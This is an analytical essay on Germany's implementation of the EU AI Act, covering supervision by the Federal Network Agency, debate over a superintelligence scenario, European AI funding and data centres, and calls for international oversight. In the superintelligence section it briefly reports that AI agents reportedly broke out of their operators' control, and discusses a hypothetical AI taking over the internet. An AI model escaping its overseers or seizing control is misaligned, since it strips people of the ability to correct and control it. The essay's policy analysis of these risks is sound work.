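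The AI Act's assessment adds a little to the GDPR assessment, but the addition is useful. The GDPR assessment starts from how data is processed, so an authority could describe its data flows very carefully and say little about what a caseworker should do when the system is wrong. The AI Act's assessment must cover that directly. The duty to notify the AI supervisor may matter even more. An organisation normally shows its GDPR assessment to the data protection authority beforehand only if a high risk remains despite its precautions. Without the AI Act's assessment, the AI supervisor would lose a chance to look at a welfare office's plans before the system affects anyone.

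The strongest reply is that thorough data protection assessments already cover most of this, and that an overworked authority may fill in a second form without thinking. That may well happen, but it would make more sense to merge the two forms, keep the extra questions and send the result to the supervisor. Deleting the assessment would lower protection somewhat, so the government's promise does not hold on this point.

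Germany probably did not get the deletion. White & Case does not mention it among the main changes, though the negotiators may have adjusted the details.

### The Federal Network Agency as supervisor

The AI Act leaves most of the supervision to the member states, which had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed this deadline by almost a year. Merz's government had been in office for only three months when the deadline passed, so the previous government shares the blame, but the Greens complained that the new one did not present its bill until March 2026. The delay also slightly weakens Germany's case for the omnibus. The omnibus text published by the Council of the EU attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to late standards and partly to member states setting up supervision late, as Germany did.

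The Bundestag adopted the implementing law on 11 June 2026, with changes from its digital committee. The official minutes (Bundestag, 2026) record the result but no vote count. In the committee the day before, the CDU/CSU and the SPD had voted for the bill, the far-right AfD and the Greens had voted against it, and Die Linke had abstained. The Bundesrat cleared the law in July, according to the testing association TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. The Bundesgesetzblatt published it on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It took effect on 29 July, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

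The main supervisor is the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which also regulates electricity, telecommunications and post. It runs a complaints office, an advice desk for companies and a test environment where start-ups can try out AI under supervision. Authorities that already check particular products or industries also check the AI used in them, with help from a new centre at the agency. Wildberger said that companies would keep the contacts they knew and that Germany was deliberately not creating an AI "super-authority". He added that the constitution limits how much the federal government can centralise.

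Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told the Science Media Center that he liked the attempt to put as much as possible in one place. The states were less satisfied. In an opinion printed by the Bundestag, the Bundesrat called for using an exception in the AI Act to keep the states' costs down, and said the principle of one authority for each product was misguided in that case. The AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities, and objected to 43 new posts at the agency and 49 million euros in extra costs a year. The Greens thought the supervisors had too few resources.

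The more serious objection concerns independence. The law sets up an "independent AI market surveillance chamber" at the agency to oversee especially sensitive uses of AI, such as by the police. Die Linke pointed out that the agency's leaders would also make up the chamber, and doubted that this met the AI Act's requirements. The Greens wanted the chamber to have the same kind of independence as the office that supervises online platforms.

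The worry is justified, because the chamber has to check authorities of the same state the agency belongs to. Its members can be free from instructions when they decide about police software and still depend on the government for the agency's budget and their own careers. This doesn't prove they will be lenient with the police. But the platform office is also part of the Network Agency, so the Greens were asking for something Germany already knows how to do. The coalition would need good reasons for rejecting it.

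The committee added two reviews of the supervisory structure, one due within 18 months of the law's start and the other within three years. The first has to be ready by the end of January 2028, about eight weeks after the duties for hiring, credit and police systems begin to apply, so only the second can show much about how well Germany supervises those systems.

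## Superintelligence and Europe's dependence on foreign AI

In September 2026 Jarzombek gave two radio interviews about the danger of very powerful AI that its developers can't control. Public alarm was high that month. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had reportedly broken out of their operators' control, according to *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. The head of the American AI company Anthropic had also called for slower development of powerful models. Nine researchers responded to that call on 14 September in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig et al., 2026). They supported regulation and testing, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

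### The interviews on WDR 5 and Inforadio

The first interview, with the public radio station WDR 5, was reported on 15 September. According to the dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, Jarzombek said that the United States and China were obviously "the players", and that Europe was something between "moderator and playing field" only because it had no comparably powerful models. He also criticised the AI Act and complained that big companies had not invested enough in European data centres.

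Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026), a news item on the same interview, reports in its headline that the government takes the warnings very seriously. This is compatible with Jarzombek's complaint about regulation, since a person can fear powerful AI and still think the AI Act is a poor response to it.

Two days later he spoke on rbb24 Inforadio, a Berlin news station. rbb's press release *Bundesdigitalministerium* quotes him as saying that there is no single, simple solution. He said that if a superintelligence arose in the United States and took over the whole internet, as some people had warned, no European law could change or stop that. He added that Wildberger had pushed hard for international monitoring and regulation.

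A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Jarzombek spoke of one conditionally, without predicting that it would arise or estimating how likely it was. *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (Fersen, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the finding that current systems lack the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, though they are making progress on relevant ones. The scenario was therefore not imminent, but a state secretary had good reason to take the question seriously.

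### Can European law influence an American developer?

Taken literally, Jarzombek's remark is almost impossible to dispute, because a fine from Brussels would not deter an AI that had taken over the internet. An American law would not deter it either, so the example reveals little about Europe in particular. The practical question is whether European law can change how a developer behaves before that happens.

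The AI Act is meant to do this. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the relevant chapter has applied since summer 2025, according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The strictest duties are for models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

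A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, and it includes loss of control among the risks they should examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are some evidence that Brussels can get commitments from American companies. But several signatories already had safety policies, so it is hard to know how much the code changed their behavior.

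The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, about six weeks before the interviews, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An absence of fines by December 2026 would therefore prove little either way. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros would risk up to 1.2 billion. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself and ultimately have it taken off the European market.

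A gap in the law strengthens Jarzombek's case considerably. Its duties depend on a model being offered in the EU, so they largely don't reach a California company that keeps its most powerful model for its own research. This is also a fairly plausible way for his scenario to begin, because a model could be dangerous before its release. A developer could also respond to strict demands by not offering its model in Europe, and Europeans would then lose the product without being any safer from it.

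He seems too pessimistic about models that companies do want to sell in Europe. Training a leading model costs so much that developers rarely make a separate one for European customers. If a test required by the EU finds a dangerous ability, the obvious remedy is to fix the model for everyone. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and few companies would give up that market to avoid a safety test. Euronews' *Czy ograniczenie rozwoju AI w UE to iluzja* (2026) asked on the day of the rbb interview whether curbing AI was an illusion for the EU, despite the promises of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but it need not be for models sold there.

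His alternative, international monitoring, also depends on rules that work before a superintelligence takes over the internet. After that, monitoring would be no better than the AI Act at stopping it. Monitoring could do more than the Act only because inspectors might get into American laboratories, where the EU has no authority, before the takeover.

One good case would be better evidence than the arguments so far. If the AI Office objected to a model and the developer changed it worldwide, European law would clearly have influence. If the developer changed only the European version, or withdrew it, Jarzombek would have been right about current models as well as superintelligence.

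### Rules or money

Jarzombek was already addressing Europe's weakness in AI in the summer. On 8 July he took part in a half-hour panel, "Creating Europe's AI Moment – Now or Never", at a developers' congress in Berlin. The organiser, WeAreDevelopers, says he is currently working out how to speed up the development and use of AI across Europe.

Jarzombek said the AI Act had not brought developers to Europe, which is an odd test of the law because attracting them was never its main purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Munich in 2025, though presumably for the customers and not because of the AI Act. It would be more interesting to claim that regulation drove developers away or kept European ones small.

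There is something to this. A start-up has to pay for legal advice long before it has much income, while a large American company can spread the same cost over hundreds of millions of users. Investors may also stay away if they can't tell which rules will apply in three years, and the EU's AI omnibus has just shown that deadlines can move. Jutta Horstmann, who speaks for the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source companies, is a critic of the ministry but partly agrees. She told Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, that models such as ChatGPT had benefited from deregulation under Donald Trump, though she objects that it has let big AI developers escape product liability when there are safety incidents.

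However, Europe was already behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years before the AI Act came into force. One can reply that companies saw the law coming, or that the GDPR had already made training data harder to use, but then the AI Act is no longer the main cause of Europe's lag.

Other countries don't fit the explanation very well either. Canada and Japan have nothing like the AI Act and have not produced a model that rivals the best American ones. China has strong models, although its government requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Chinese rules mostly concern political content, so they may burden engineers less than European ones do. Still, a country can evidently regulate AI quite heavily and be one of Jarzombek's "players".

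Horstmann's other explanation was the "obscene" amount of money that goes into AI in the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars, several times the 7.4 billion euros that all German start-ups had raised in 2024. Simplification alone would not close that gap.

Germany also lost one of its few independent AI developers when the Canadian company Cohere bought the start-up Aleph Alpha. Menhard describes the purchase as the main result so far of the German government's technology alliance with Canada. Wildberger says on the BMDS website that AI will bring growth "only for those who build it, not just buy it". By that standard the sale was at best a mixed success, although Cohere may give Aleph Alpha's engineers resources they would not have had alone.

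Jarzombek would probably accept much of this, because in the same interview he blamed industry's reluctance to invest. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, combined the two complaints more sharply, wanting "not 50 new articles but 50 billion euros", as naTemat's *Nie 50 nowych artykułów, a 50 mld euro* puts it in its title. The evidence suggests that, at least for leading models, the 50 billion would help more than cutting 50 articles of law.

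### Orders for Telekom and Schwarz

On WDR 5, Jarzombek said the money should come from industry, whose orders would create the demand for Telekom, Schwarz "and others" to build the data centres that Germany and Europe need. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, Deutsche Telekom plans to enter the business on a large scale, and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, had recently announced a data centre near Rostock that will cost billions.

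This is close to what he wanted for rockets, except that the first customer is a car maker or a chemical company instead of the state. A data centre costs a lot before it earns anything, and its chips soon become outdated. An owner with ten-year contracts can borrow more cheaply than one without guaranteed customers. The arrangement also fits his old rule that private investors should carry much of the risk, since a company will make sure it needs the computing power it pays for.

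Each company has little reason to be the first to pay for European data centres. Europe may gain from having them, but a manufacturer that signs an expensive contract with Telekom bears the extra cost alone and shares the benefit with all its competitors. If an American cloud provider is cheaper or better, the manufacturer will sensibly choose it and hope that others protect Europe's sovereignty. This is normally an argument for public money, or for the state to place large orders itself, as Jarzombek once recommended.

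The EU has a public plan for seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing advanced models. Jarzombek said they would not be enough, because anything the state does is complicated and slow. So far he is right about the speed. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. At the end of July 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Standerski* (2026) reported that the tender would open within days and that consortia would have 15 weeks to bid. That put the deadline just for bids in mid-November, more than a year and a half after the announcement.

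Energy is the other common explanation for Europe's lag, and its cost can be roughly estimated. A gigafactory is supposed to have about 100,000 advanced chips. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the centre draws 150 megawatts and, running constantly, uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Every extra cent per kilowatt-hour then adds 13 million euros a year. If electricity were ten cents more expensive than in the United States, the centre would pay an extra 130 million euros a year, which is a lot but small compared with the several billion euros for chips and buildings. A long wait for a grid connection could do more harm than high electricity prices.

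Data centres alone would not give Europe a significant role in AI, either. The most capable models in use in Germany come from the United States, Horstmann pointed out, and are deeply integrated into the programs and operating systems people already use. A German company could rent computing power from Schwarz and run an American model on it. The company would have better control of its data but would be just as dependent on the American developer for the model. Horstmann thinks only open-source models and applications offer full control.

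The gigafactories may eventually settle the argument about whether regulation holds back European AI. Their users will have far more computing power than European developers have now, but under the same AI Act. If they produce models that come close to the American ones, the real obstacle was a lack of money and chips. If they still move to California despite having both, the rules may be the reason.

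### The government after the interviews

Jarzombek could point to Wildberger's recent push for international oversight. In early September, after the incidents with AI agents, the minister called for an international authority modelled on nuclear oversight and said that "the risks are real", according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). In May, however, he had said on television that Europe needed much more freedom to build products and that regulating the development phase itself was "impossible", as osna.fm's *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation* reported. The two positions are compatible only if he wants freedom for ordinary products and inspections for a few extremely powerful models.

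The nuclear comparison is partly encouraging. In *Ist KI überhaupt regulierbar?*, Ruhdorfer (2026) recounts historical attempts to stop a technology, such as the medieval church's ban on crossbows, but notes in her subtitle that control did work for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count uranium and visit reactors. Inspectors could perhaps count AI chips and visit data centres, but a thief could copy a finished model onto a hard drive, which is impossible with a reactor. The nuclear powers also accept the agency's inspections only voluntarily and choose which facilities to open. This is a problem for Europe, because an AI authority built on the same pattern would have the least power over the United States and China, the two countries Jarzombek was worried about.

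Euronews' *Tylko osoby o wysokim IQ mogą się zgłaszać* (2026) reported on 21 September that Trump opposed the calls to slow AI down. A few days later, the White House announced a direct channel to China for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's opportunities and risks, according to Deutschlandfunk's *USA und China planen direkten Austausch über Zwischenfälle* (2026). This is a small step towards the oversight Wildberger wants, but the US and China agreed on it between themselves, without a European moderator. That supports Jarzombek's description of Europe rather well.

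Deutschlandfunk's *Wildberger regt internationale Regulierung an* (2026) reported on 26 September that Wildberger wanted closer international cooperation on AI regulation. At the end of the month, he demanded more safety from AI companies, citing a growing number of incidents with AI that acts autonomously (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026)).

The government was more concrete in its answer to a parliamentary question, which the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) summarised on 27 October. It said that the safety of powerful AI needed more research, that it was expanding its own ability to analyse and assess advanced models independently, and that it was working for shared safety standards. This answer is more useful than Jarzombek's, though it does not contradict him, since he had ruled out only a legal remedy for an AI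 already beyond control. A country without a leading model can still employ people who know how to test one, and their findings could help the AI Office decide when to intervene. The value of this testing depends largely on whether American companies give German testers access before a release, and on whether the testers can examine more than the finished product.

By then the government's tone had already become more cheerful. On 7 October it appeared with the testing association TÜV to spread what n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026) called constructive optimism. According to Menhard, Wildberger put people who raise doubts about AI in "Team No" at the government's digital summit and invited everyone to join his "Team Yes". Menhard also complained that the organisers had left civil society out or moved it to side events. On 1 December the CDU published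 an article on AI as an "economic turbo" (Kerl, 2026, *Bundesregierung fördert KI*). But anyone who tests advanced models for the ministry will sometimes have to raise doubts about AI.
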